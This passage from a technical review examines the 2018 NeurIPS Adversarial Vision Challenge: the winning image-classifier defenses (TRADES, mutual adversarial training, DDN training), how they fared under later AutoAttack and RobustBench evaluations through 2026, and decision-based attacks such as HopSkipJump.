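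Adversarial logit pairing, the method behind one of the challenge's baselines, had a penalty similar to the one in TRADES. However, it created the attacked image by raising the loss for the correct label, then measured the difference between raw scores. TRADES uses a single measure both to find the nearby image and to penalize the network.

The paper also proves a bound for the two-class case, where $f(x)$ is a single score whose sign gives the label:

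$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^{*}_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^{*}_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)$$

The left side is the amount by which the robust error exceeds $R^{*}_{\text{nat}}$, the lowest natural error that any classifier could achieve. On the right, $\phi$ is a smooth loss that replaces the count of errors, which is too hard to minimize directly. The first term is the network's excess smooth loss on clean images, $R_\phi(f) - R^{*}_\phi$, which $\psi^{-1}$ converts into an error rate. The second term grows when the scores for $x$ and $x'$ have opposite signs. A small right side therefore guarantees a robust error close to $R^{*}_{\text{nat}}$.

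In a test on handwritten 1s and 3s, the two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007. The paper also proves that no better bound of this kind can hold for every dataset. But the guarantee depends on finding the true maximum in the last term, which training only approximates. The challenge required a version for many classes, which the paper calls a heuristic extension. The theory explains why the loss has two terms but doesn't certify the winning model's robustness.

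### The training loop and the ensemble

For each batch of training images, TRADES works as follows:

1. Copy each image and add a tiny amount of random noise, with a typical size of 0.001 per value.
2. Compute how the difference between the outputs for the copy and the original changes with each value of the copy. Move every value by a fixed step in the direction that increases the difference.
3. If the copy is now too far from the original, bring it back within $\epsilon$.
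4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Compute both terms of the loss and adjust the network's weights to reduce their sum.

The first step adds noise because an exact copy would have the same output as the original. The difference between the outputs would be at its minimum, where the gradient is zero, so the search would never start. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the search took ten steps of 0.007 and could change each value by up to 0.031, or about 8 brightness levels. Each step requires running the network forward and backward, which is why adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

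Petuum-CMU expanded the training set to 550,000 images by adding altered copies and trained three networks independently. The final model summed their raw scores, weighting ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 at 0.25 each and ResNet-152 at 0.5, and returned the class with the highest total. Suppose an attack gives "cat" a lead of 1 over "airplane" in both smaller networks, while "airplane" leads by 4 in the largest. The total favors "airplane" by 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 1.5, so the label doesn't change. An attacker has to find a perturbation that changes the top class in the weighted sum, although a perturbation that changes one network's label often works on others trained in the same way.

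Tests with transferred attacks suggest that higher accuracy on clean images was an important part of TRADES's advantage. On CIFAR-10, a TRADES network had 88.6% accuracy on clean images, compared with 85.5% for a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues. Perturbations made on an ordinary network lowered these figures to 87.6% and 84.4%. Perturbations made on the other robust network lowered the TRADES network's accuracy by 18.5 percentage points and the Mądry network's by 19.5. Most of the TRADES network's lead in these tests was therefore already present on clean images.

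### Wilson: transferred examples that stop early

NeurIPS lists Wilson's talk as "Towards More Effective Black-Box Adversarial Training". The team's main idea was its method for transferring adversarial examples from other networks. It first trained a network on PGD attacks with random starting points. It also trained a VGG-11 and an Inception-V4, and took the ResNet-18 baseline from the organizers. To make a transferred example, it followed the gradient of one of these three networks until the adversarially trained network misclassified the example. It stored the results and mixed them with PGD examples in every training batch.

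Stopping early adapts the strength of the attack to each image. If one image's label changes at a distance of 0.5 along the surrogate's path and another's at 3, an attack with a fixed distance of 1 would go twice as far as necessary on the first and fail on the second. Wilson's examples would end just past 0.5 and 3. The team tried extensively to train on transferred examples made without early stopping, but those did not improve performance.

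The PGD attack could change each value by up to 4 in steps of 1. These units are presumably brightness levels, since the challenge's models took values from 0 to 255. Changing every value by 4 levels gives an L2 distance of 1.7 after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1. The transferred attack took L2 steps of 10, or only 0.04 on the same scale, so it could stop very close to the boundary.

Wilson's second technique, mutual adversarial training, trains several networks together. One network receives an attacked image, and the others receive the clean version. The loss for network $i$ then includes the penalty

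$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{j\neq i}\, p_j(x)\;\Big\|\; p_i\big(\mathrm{ADV}[x]\big)\Big)$$

where $p_j(x)$ is the list of probabilities from network $j$, $\mathrm{ADV}[x]$ is the attacked image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. If two other networks give "cat" 80% and 60% on the clean image, their average is 70%. If network $i$ gives it only 40% on the attacked image, the penalty in a two-class problem is 0.18, and it falls to zero as network $i$ approaches 70%. The networks take turns as network $i$ on every batch.

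This penalty resembles the stability term in TRADES, which also compares a network's output on an attacked image with a clean image's output. TRADES takes the clean output from the same network, while Wilson uses the average output of the network's peers, which is less likely to reproduce one network's mistakes. The technique showed promising results against black-box attacks on CIFAR-10 but only a marginal improvement on Tiny ImageNet, so it probably contributed little to the team's second-place finish.

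The team used three networks. It trained one ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training and the other two networks, including a second ResNet-18, with the mutual version. It reported that combining the three mainly improved accuracy on clean images. The team ran its experiments on a single consumer graphics card, a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, and found that larger batches improved the results further.

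### JeromeR: training on the closest adversarial example

JeromeR also used DDN, the gradient attack that supplied directions for its winning untargeted entry, to make training examples. DDN lengthens the perturbation by 5% when the image is labeled correctly and shortens it by 5% when the label is wrong. In an example with a fixed direction and the boundary at a distance of 0.8, the length starts at 1. The unaltered image has the correct label, so the first perturbation has a length of 1.05. That is past the boundary, so DDN shortens it six times, to 0.772, where the label is correct again. The next length is 0.810, and the search continues back and forth across the boundary.

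Rony and colleagues derived the 5% from the number of iterations. The smallest change to an 8-bit image is one brightness level in one value, and a change just under 1.5 levels rounds to it. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, 1.5 levels is about 0.0059. Shrinking a length of 1 by 5% a hundred times gives almost exactly that, so even a run of 100 iterations can reach the smallest perturbations.

The training examples answer a different question from those of Mądry and colleagues:

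$$\text{DDN:}\;\; \min_{\delta}\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \;\text{ with a wrong label for } x+\delta \qquad\qquad \text{Mądry:}\;\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

DDN searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, while the fixed-distance method searches for the highest loss within a set limit. If two images have boundaries 0.3 and 1.5 away and the limit is 1, the fixed-distance method will usually move both by the full 1, far past the first one's boundary. DDN stops just past 0.3 on the first image. On the second, it finds an example at 1.5, which JeromeR's training shortens to 1, so the label stays correct.

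The network learns from images close to its current boundary, and each adjustment should push that boundary outward. Rony and colleagues acknowledged that their method lacks the theoretical guarantees of the worst-case approach. But they pointed out that the worst-case approach also has to approximate its maximum in practice, and argued for comparing the two by experiment. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 89.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 87.3% for Mądry and colleagues' network, although the two networks had slightly different designs.

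The challenge entry was a single ResNeXt-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Rony and Hafemann trained it on DDN examples for nine passes through Tiny ImageNet. Starting from a pretrained network saved a lot of computation, because DDN has to run on every batch. Rony and colleagues similarly trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes on clean images and only 30 on attacked ones. The method didn't change the network's design or slow classification, so the 40-millisecond limit was less of a constraint than for an ensemble.

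The two published descriptions give different maximum lengths for a training perturbation. The limit is 2.0 in the team's account in the final report, but 1 in the training command in the code that Rony and Hafemann released. Spread evenly over an image, a perturbation of length 2.0 changes each pixel value by 4.6 brightness levels, and one of length 1 changes it by 2.3. The difference matters for anyone reproducing the entry. If the leaderboard shows the final results, the best untargeted attack had a median distance of 1.6 against the top models, which is between the two limits.

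### How large the lead was

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* reports that Petuum-CMU was 11.41% ahead of the runner-up in mean L2 distance. Petuum-CMU also won under the official rules, which used a median, but its margin there may have been different. The text of the organizers' final report gives the ranking without the scores.

The attack scores give a rough idea of how robust the winning defenses were. If JeromeR's final score in the untargeted track was 1.600, at least half of that attack's distances against the five best models were 1.6 or less. At least one of those models must then have had a median distance of 1.6 or less against this attack alone, and the other four attacks could only lower its score. So changes averaging less than four brightness levels per value could fool at least one of the top five defenses on half the images.

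Petuum-CMU's model was also tested against its own team's attack, which came third in the untargeted track and took its gradients from a ResNet-34 trained with TRADES. This attack was probably harder for Petuum-CMU's defense to resist than for the others, since perturbations transfer well between similar robust networks. Brendel and colleagues found that all three winners were substantially more robust than the ResNet-18 and logit-pairing baselines under the challenge's conditions. However, they found that only a small part of the improvement carried over to attacks with full access to the models.

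### Ensemble adversarial training and the missing denoisers

Brunner and colleagues wrote in December 2018 that most winning models used variations of ensemble adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbations generated with other, fixed networks. They learned this from personal correspondence, before most teams had published their methods. Only Wilson's entry clearly fits this description, and it replaced the original method's one- or two-step attacks with longer ones that stopped early. Petuum-CMU and JeromeR instead generated their training examples with the network they were training.

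The discrepancy has two plausible explanations. Brunner and colleagues may have been counting the top five models, while the final report describes only three. Or their correspondents may have meant ensembles of adversarially trained networks, which would cover Petuum-CMU as well as Wilson. It is easy to confuse an ensemble that votes on a label with a collection of networks that supplies training examples.

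Brunner and colleagues also wrote that denoisers were "notably absent" from the top entries. A denoiser had won the defense track a year earlier. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes that entry, which placed a separately trained denoiser in front of each of four networks and averaged their scores. The team trained the denoisers on 14 kinds of attack, all limited to changing each pixel value by at most 16 brightness levels. This training suited the generic attacks of 2017 better than those of 2018, which could adjust each image to the model under attack.

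The 2018 ban on random classifiers ruled out another successful approach from 2017, though not denoising. The second-placed defense in 2017 randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. The entry with the best worst-case result that year also altered images at random, and according to Tramèr and colleagues, it kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack, far more than the winning denoiser did.

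Both of those 2017 defenses used a network that Tramèr and colleagues had trained with ensemble adversarial training, as did most of the final submissions that year. Two of the denoising winner's four networks were also trained this way. Adversarial training was therefore already common in 2017, and the leading teams of 2018 improved it instead of adding a filter.

Denoising did well in another 2018 contest, the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports winning the defense track with a network that combined adversarial training with denoising of its internal features. The network reached 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attackers, where an image counted as correct only if the network withstood all of them. The absence of denoisers from the top of the Adversarial Vision Challenge is therefore weak evidence against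 denoising in general, especially when combined with adversarial training.

### A classifier based on distances

At least one high-ranking entry used a different kind of output layer. Saralajew, Rees and colleagues (2018), in *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers*, combined a ResNet-50 with learning vector quantization. This older method stores one or more typical points, called prototypes, for each class and assigns an input to the class of the nearest prototype. The team counted 312 participants and reported that its entry finished in the top 20. Team members Lars Holdijk and Sascha Saralajew presented a poster at the conference.

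In this design, the network first converts an image into a list of features. The last layer computes the squared distance $d_k$ from that list to the prototype of each class $k$ and applies the softmax function to $-d_k$, so the nearest prototype gets the highest probability. With two features, an image at (2, 1) is at a squared distance of 1 from a "cat" prototype at (2, 2) and 4 from an "airplane" prototype at (0, 1). The probability of "cat" is $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 95%. Training adjusts the prototypes and the rest of the network together.

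Saralajew and colleagues hoped that distances would make networks more robust, because every point close enough to a prototype is certain to get the same label. But this holds for distances between features, and a small change to an image can still move its features a long way. The new layer is also less unusual than it looks. Writing $h$ for the features and $w_k$ for a prototype, the squared distance is

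$$d_k = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\,h\cdot w_k + \lVert w_k\rVert^2$$

The term $\lVert h\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. With one prototype per class, this leaves an ordinary output layer whose constant terms depend on its weights.

The network reached 67.4% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet's validation images with 25% fewer parameters than the version with ordinary output layers. Saralajew and colleagues cited its top-20 finish as a sign of robustness, but they published no comparison with the same network using an ordinary output layer, so it is unclear how much the prototypes contributed. They also planned to let such networks reject inputs that are far from every prototype, which would have been counterproductive under the challenge's rule on unclassified images.

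## How the submitted models and their methods fared under full access, 2018 to 2026

A high score in the challenge meant that five attacks, each limited to 1,000 queries per image, had found only large perturbations, though smaller ones might have existed. After the competition, Brendel and colleagues therefore attacked five of the models with full access to their gradients: the three winning defenses, the undefended ResNet-18 baseline and the ResNet-50 baseline trained with adversarial logit pairing.

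### The organizers' white-box test

Each model was tested against the five baseline attacks from the first round, the five winning untargeted attacks and four gradient-based attacks. The winning defenses were substantially more robust than the baseline models against the first two sets, which use only the model's predicted labels. They were also more robust against the gradient-based attacks, but Brendel and colleagues write that the improvement carried over only "to a small extent".

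The organizers' summary leaves open how much of the gain was real, because a stronger attack shortens all the distances and so shrinks the differences between them. Suppose label-only attacks need distances of 1.0 on a baseline and 2.0 on a winner, while gradient attacks need 0.3 and 0.6. The winner's lead falls from 1.0 to 0.3, but the winner is still twice as robust as the baseline. If the gradient attacks need 0.3 and 0.4 instead, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.33, and much of the apparent gain was only resistance to weak attacks.

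The test also showed that the winning attacks came much closer to the strength of the gradient attacks than the baseline attacks had. The final scores were therefore less inflated than the early ones, though they still overstated robustness. Brendel and colleagues concluded that the operator of a deployed system should not feel safe merely because the system hides its internals or limits queries.

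### Adversarial logit pairing

One of the two baselines relied on a defense that other researchers broke in July 2018, the month the challenge opened. Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give similar raw scores, or logits, to an image and an attacked copy:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\, D\big(f(\theta,x),\, f(\theta,x+\delta^*)\big)\big]$$

Here $f$ gives the raw scores, $D$ measures the difference between two sets of scores, $\delta^*$ is the perturbation found by the training attack and $\lambda$ weights the penalty. The method's inventors reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 16 brightness levels, compared with 1.5% for the method of Mądry and colleagues.

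Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that the method's inventors had released. Raising the number of gradient steps from 20 to 100 in the inventors' own evaluation code lowered accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues then wrote a standard PGD attack. Run for up to 1,000 steps, it lowered accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong label for 98.6% of images. Untargeted attacks lowered accuracy to 0.1%.

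Plots of the loss around individual images suggested why 20 steps had not been enough. The loss surface was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary network's, so gradient descent needed more steps to find the adversarial examples that were still there. Engstrom and colleagues also noted that logit pairing, unlike the method of Mądry and colleagues, computes its main loss on clean images and uses a training attack that aims for a particular wrong label instead of looking for the worst perturbation. The inventors of logit pairing acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

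The challenge cannot have used that ImageNet model unchanged, because its baseline had to sort images into the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. The inventors had also released a version adapted to Tiny ImageNet, which Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested separately in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. This version is probably the challenge's baseline, since both are ResNet-50s trained for Tiny ImageNet with this method, and Alexey Kurakin co-invented logit pairing and helped organize the challenge. But neither Mosbach's group nor the organizers say that the two are the same model.

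Mosbach and colleagues used targeted attacks with random target classes and the same limit of 16 brightness levels. The table gives the percentage of images each network still labeled correctly.

| Tiny ImageNet network | No attack | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, best of 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.0 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Released logit-pairing model | 72.0 | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
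| Adversarial training | 41.2 | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 37.0 | 25.4 | 19.6 | 16.5 |

After the strongest attack, the adversarially trained network still classifies more than four times as many images correctly as the released model, although the released model looks like the most robust of the four after ten attack steps. The released model's high accuracy on unaltered images is partly due to its earlier training on the full ImageNet, which the other three networks did not have.

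On CIFAR-10, Mosbach and colleagues found that a network trained with logit pairing kept 10.7% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for the better of two adversarially trained networks. They could not tell whether the network was more robust or just harder to attack because its loss surface was bumpier. A bumpy surface can also hinder attacks that don't use the model's gradients. On handwritten digits, a network trained with a related defense called logit squeezing kept 54.1% accuracy under a score-based attack, but only 5.0% under PGD with 10,000 random starts.

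These results don't show how fragile the challenge's baseline was at the smaller distances relevant to the competition. Changing every value of a challenge image by 16 levels gives an L2 distance of about 7, more than four times the best score on the untargeted leaderboard. A model that fails at that distance may still withstand smaller changes. Better evidence comes from the organizers' own test, in which the baseline was less robust than all three winners.

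### TRADES in its own paper

The best evidence on TRADES, the winning method, comes from CIFAR-10. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* reports tests of two networks trained with different weights on the stability term, which penalizes changes in output between an image and its neighbors. The attacks had full access to the networks and could change each pixel value by up to 0.031, or 7.9 brightness levels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

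| Attack | Weight 1 | Weight 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 | 84.9 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.1 | 56.6 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 48.9 | 56.4 |
| DeepFool | 59.1 | 61.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 84.0 | 81.2 |

The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47.0% accuracy under the 20-step attack. Results for 20 and 1,000 steps were nearly identical, which is reassuring because logit pairing had failed this check.

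The last row shows that a weak attack can make the less robust network rank higher. Carlini–Wagner lowered each network's accuracy by only about four points, probably because it looks for small L2 distances and does not try to stay within a limit on each pixel value. Under such a weak attack, the ranking mostly follows accuracy on clean images. The challenge's label-only attacks were far stronger, but any weakness in them would also have favored models that were accurate on clean images.

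The results for the network with weight 1 may also help explain why the challenge gains carried over so poorly. This network led one trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues by about four points when the attacker's gradients came from another robust network, but by only two points when attacks used its own gradients. The second comparison uses a different copy of the Mądry network. With weight 6, the lead under full access was almost ten points. Brendel and colleagues do not give the weight that Petuum-CMU used, but a team that chose a small weight to protect clean accuracy, which the scoring rewarded, would have given up some robustness to gradient attacks.

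### AutoAttack

All of these figures depend on which attack the researchers chose and how they set it up. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no adjustment for each model:

1. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size and raises the usual training loss.
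2. Auto-PGD again, with a different loss and aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation.
4. Square Attack, a score-based attack that changes random square patches and uses up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. To save time, the program runs each attack only on the images where the earlier ones failed.

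Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the permitted perturbation. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found. It does the same if the best loss has not improved since the previous check and that check left the step size unchanged. The large early steps search the permitted region, and the smaller later steps refine the best point found.

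The second loss deals with the problem that defeated early attacks on defensive distillation, where very large scores make the gradient vanish. Let $c$ be the score of the correct class and $w$ the highest score of any wrong class, and let $s_1$ and $s_3$ be the highest and third-highest scores overall. The difference of logits ratio is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{w - c}{s_1 - s_3}$$

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class first, the ratio is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change the ratio, but it raises the probability of the correct class from 87% to a number that the computer rounds to 1, and the gradient of the usual loss becomes zero. AutoAttack uses a variant of this formula for its targeted runs.

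The four attacks can give very different results on the same defense. On one CIFAR-10 defense, Auto-PGD left 89.5% accuracy with the usual loss and 0% with the new loss. On another, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%.

Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, the original figure was only 0.03 points lower and came from an attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation.

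### How TRADES compared with its rivals

TRADES lost 3.4 points, falling to 53.1%. Mądry and colleagues' network lost 3.0 points, falling to 44.0%, so TRADES kept nearly all of its lead.

Eight of the other CIFAR-10 networks in the test had higher reported robust accuracy than TRADES under comparable limits. Three still scored higher when tested: one trained with extra unlabeled images (59.5%), one pretrained on another dataset (54.9%) and one from a study of overfitting (53.4%). The other five scored below even the Mądry network.

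| CIFAR-10 method | Claimed robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, first network | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.6% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, second network | 58.6% | 29.4% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.2% | 34.2% |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.0% |

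Anyone choosing a defense from published figures in 2019 could easily have picked one of these five over TRADES.

A model's lead doesn't always shrink when attackers have full access. TRADES was 6.3 points ahead of the Mądry network under Square Attack alone, which uses only the model's output scores, and 9.0 points ahead under all of AutoAttack. The small carry-over in the organizers' test may therefore be due as much to the submitted models and the baselines as to TRADES as a method.

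AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, criticized the 2017 and 2018 NeurIPS challenges for testing models against specific attacks and ending on a fixed date, so that they could identify only the best defenses of their time. The leaderboard stays open and accepts results from outside attacks that reduce a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does.

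RobustBench excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, give random outputs or run an optimization procedure for each image, since these features can defeat standard attacks without making a model robust. The challenge also banned random outputs but needed no rule on gradients, because its attackers never saw the target's gradients. However, Croce and colleagues did not consider label-only attacks a sufficient test, noting that a leaderboard based on RayS, then a leading attack of this kind, still tended to overestimate robust accuracy.

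In April 2026, RobustBench ranked TRADES, the challenge's winning method, 67th of 99 CIFAR-10 networks under the L∞ limit and the Mądry network 79th. But among networks from 2019 or earlier, TRADES ranked fourth overall and first among those trained without extra data.

### DDN training

JeromeR's defense trained a network on the closest adversarial examples that the DDN attack could find. Rony and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10 with three gradient attacks, keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image.

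| CIFAR-10 network | Median L2 distance | Accuracy within 0.5 | Accuracy within 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.12 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 0.58 | 56.1% | 24.4% |
| DDN training | 0.82 | 67.6% | 39.9% |

The DDN network's lead of 11.5 points at a distance of 0.5 comes from an uneven comparison. DDN training limits the L2 distance, which the test also measured. Mądry and colleagues had trained their network against a limit on each pixel value, and RobustBench lists that network only under that limit. The test therefore does not show that training on the closest adversarial example works better than training on the worst one within a fixed distance.

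AutoAttack lowered the DDN network's robust accuracy only slightly, to 66.4%. But DDN lost its earlier lead when Croce and Hein compared it with four other CIFAR-10 networks trained for L2 robustness. It came fourth of the five, while the best reached 72.9% and a 2019 network from a public code library called Robustness reached 69.2%.

Later L2 networks are much stronger. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average robust accuracy of 76.4% for the 20 L2 networks on RobustBench, ten points above the DDN network. In the L∞ category, TRADES had a robust accuracy of 53.1%, close to the 53.4% average of the 98 robust networks.

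These two CIFAR-10 leaderboard results test the training methods, not the models that competed in 2018. The leaderboard's CIFAR-10 L∞ list has no entry for the combination of transferred examples and mutual training used by Wilson, which came second.

### Distances and accuracies

The challenge used median distances on Tiny ImageNet, while later tests measured accuracy at a fixed distance on CIFAR-10. The two measures can rank the same models differently. In the invented example below, each network is tested on five images, and a distance of zero means the network mislabels the unaltered image.

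| | Distances to the nearest adversarial example | Median | Accuracy within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network X | 0, 0.4, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.9 | 60% |
| Network Y | 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 2.0 | 0.7 | 80% |

Network X would win under the challenge's rules, but Y would win on a leaderboard with a limit of 0.5. Y would also have the higher average distance, 0.82 to 0.68, which is the measure the TRADES paper used for its 11.41% lead.

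The measures can be compared at one distance, the median, where accuracy is about 50%. In the tests by Rony and colleagues, the DDN network's accuracy is 67.6% at a distance of 0.5 and 39.9% at 1.0, and it passes 50% at 0.82. A challenge model with a median of 1.6 would have a robust accuracy of about 50% at that distance, against the attacks that produced the score. Its accuracy at 0.5 or 3 cannot be worked out from the score.

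L2 and L∞ limits allow different changes. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L∞ limit of 8 brightness levels permits shifting every value by 8, which is an L2 distance of 1.74. An L2 limit of 0.5 forbids that shift but permits changing a single value by 128 levels, 16 times the L∞ limit. A network can be strong against one kind of change and weaker against the other.

Image size also affects the comparison. An L2 distance of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by 2.3 levels. The same change on a challenge image, which has four times as many values, gives a distance of 1.0. Adjusting for size still leaves a difference in the number of classes. An attacker has 199 wrong labels to aim for in the challenge, which used Tiny ImageNet, compared with nine on CIFAR-10.

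Rankings are easier to compare, as long as the models in each ranking faced the same attacks and the same kind of limit. The distances that two attacks find on one model are also comparable. If a label-only attack needs 1.6 and a gradient attack needs 0.8, the label-only score overstates robustness at least twofold. That ratio can differ between models. In the results of Rony and colleagues, DeepFool's median distance was 3.5 times the best known on the ordinary network but only 1.4 times on the DDN network. Weak attacks usually make a defense look better than it is, but here DeepFool alone understated the DDN network's advantage over the Mądry network. It made the DDN network appear 17% more robust, compared with 40% when judged by all three attacks.

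In their white-box test, the organizers applied all three sets of attacks to the same submitted models, which avoids most of these problems. The test is still the most direct evidence about the 2018 entries.

### The best models by 2026

A network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) held the CIFAR-10 record on RobustBench in April 2026, with 73.7%, more than 20 points above TRADES. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed that network first in June 2026. The leaderboard had no entries from 2025 or 2026, so progress on this test may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models.

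Most of the improvement since 2018 came with more data and larger networks. The record network has 94 layers, compared with 34 for TRADES, and was trained on 300 million artificial images. All of the top ten entries either used at least 20 million artificial images or built on a network that had. The best entry with TRADES's architecture and no extra or artificial images reached 58.0%, only five points above TRADES.

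Networks still do much worse on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best network on RobustBench kept 42.7% accuracy under the same limit. Bunzel reports an average accuracy of 46.7% for 30 ImageNet networks, with changes of up to 4 levels per value.

Robust networks also still classify unaltered images less accurately than ordinary ones. The CIFAR-10 networks in the L∞ category averaged 87.5%, 12 points below the best ordinary classifier. Part of that gap comes from older or smaller designs, and the robust networks averaged 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. TRADES scored about ten points below the 95.3% that its architecture reaches with ordinary training. The ten most robust networks averaged 93.7%, so recent methods have narrowed the gap while also raising robust accuracy.

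AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. It raised the record network's AutoAttack score from 73.7% to 75.3%. RobustBench then recorded an attack adapted to the new operation, which lowered the figure to 73.1%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. The same happened to MeanSparse's two other high-ranking entries, one on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100. VanillaBench, published in July 2026, still lists the version with 75.3% as the most robust.

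*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports an experiment in which people also failed to correctly label many of the attacked images that the record network got wrong. The attack had changed these images so much that the original label may no longer be right, so not all of the remaining errors are failures by the network. The paper also estimates that accuracy on this test would level off below 100% however much computing power went into training. A fixed limit of 8 levels is too large for some images. The challenge partly avoided this problem by looking for the smallest perturbation on each image.

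### Did the challenge pick defenses that last?

TRADES and DDN training held up in later tests. They lost 3.4 and 1.2 percentage points to AutoAttack, while several other defenses lost more than 20. By contrast, stronger attacks later reduced the accuracy of denoising, the winning approach in the 2017 competition, to 0%. Attacks in 2017 could not query the models, but those in 2018 could adjust each image to the model they were attacking, which made it harder for a defense to win by resisting only generic attacks.

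Adversarial training was already known to work before the challenge. Rony and colleagues noted in 2018 that Mądry and colleagues' method was the only defense to have survived a broad series of white-box attacks. Skilled teams therefore had good reason to choose adversarial training whatever the scoring rules were, and all three winning teams built on it. The challenge added a ranking of its variants, but that ranking is hard to check. The top two entries each combined three networks and the third used one, so the order may reflect the ensembles as much as the training methods.

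It is also unclear how well the challenge rejected fragile defenses. The logit-pairing baseline, the clearest case, ranked below the winners. But entrants submitted about 2,000 models, and the organizers' final report describes only three in detail. Some of the others may have scored well by resisting transferred perturbations and random search while remaining easy to fool with gradients. Everyone in the final scoring had to release their code, so researchers could still run AutoAttack on any of those models whose trained weights survive and compare the results with the challenge's ranking.

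## How decision-based attacks developed from 2019 to 2026

The leading teams of 2018 used surrogate models to choose the directions of their steps, because random steps made little progress with 1,000 labels. Five months after the results came out, *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) showed how to find a useful direction from the labels alone. The Boundary Attack discards every step that brings back the correct label. HopSkipJump uses these failed steps as well as the successful ones, because the direction of a failed step leads back across the boundary.

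### HopSkipJump

The attack starts, like the Boundary Attack, from an image that the model already labels wrongly. It then repeats three steps:

1. Search by repeated halving along the line from the current image to the original, and stop just on the wrong-label side of the boundary.
2. Query many points very close to this boundary image, in random directions, and combine their labels into an estimate of the boundary's normal, the direction that leads straight away from the boundary.
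3. Move along the estimated normal, deeper into the wrong-label region. If the label turns correct, halve the step until it is wrong again.

The second step uses the formula

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

Here $x_t$ is the boundary image, the $u_b$ are $B$ random directions of length 1, and $\delta$ is the small distance from $x_t$ to each test point. The function $\phi$ is +1 if the model labels a test point incorrectly and −1 if it labels it correctly, so the sum reverses directions that lead to a correct label.

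Suppose that in a two-pixel image the wrong-label region lies upward, and that the four random directions are (0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) and (0, −1). The first two give a wrong label and stay as they are. The other two give the correct label, so they are reversed to (−0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The average of the four is (−0.25, 0.75), which is within 19 degrees of straight up.

In the two-pixel image used earlier, the original is at (0.3, 0.2) and the boundary is where the second pixel equals 0.45. The search from (0.7, 0.5) first reaches the boundary at (0.633, 0.45), which is 0.417 from the original. With a perfect estimate of the normal, the attack then moves straight up by the same distance, to (0.633, 0.867). The line from there to the original crosses the boundary at (0.425, 0.45), which is 0.280 from the original. A second round reduces the distance to 0.260, and the minimum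 is 0.25.

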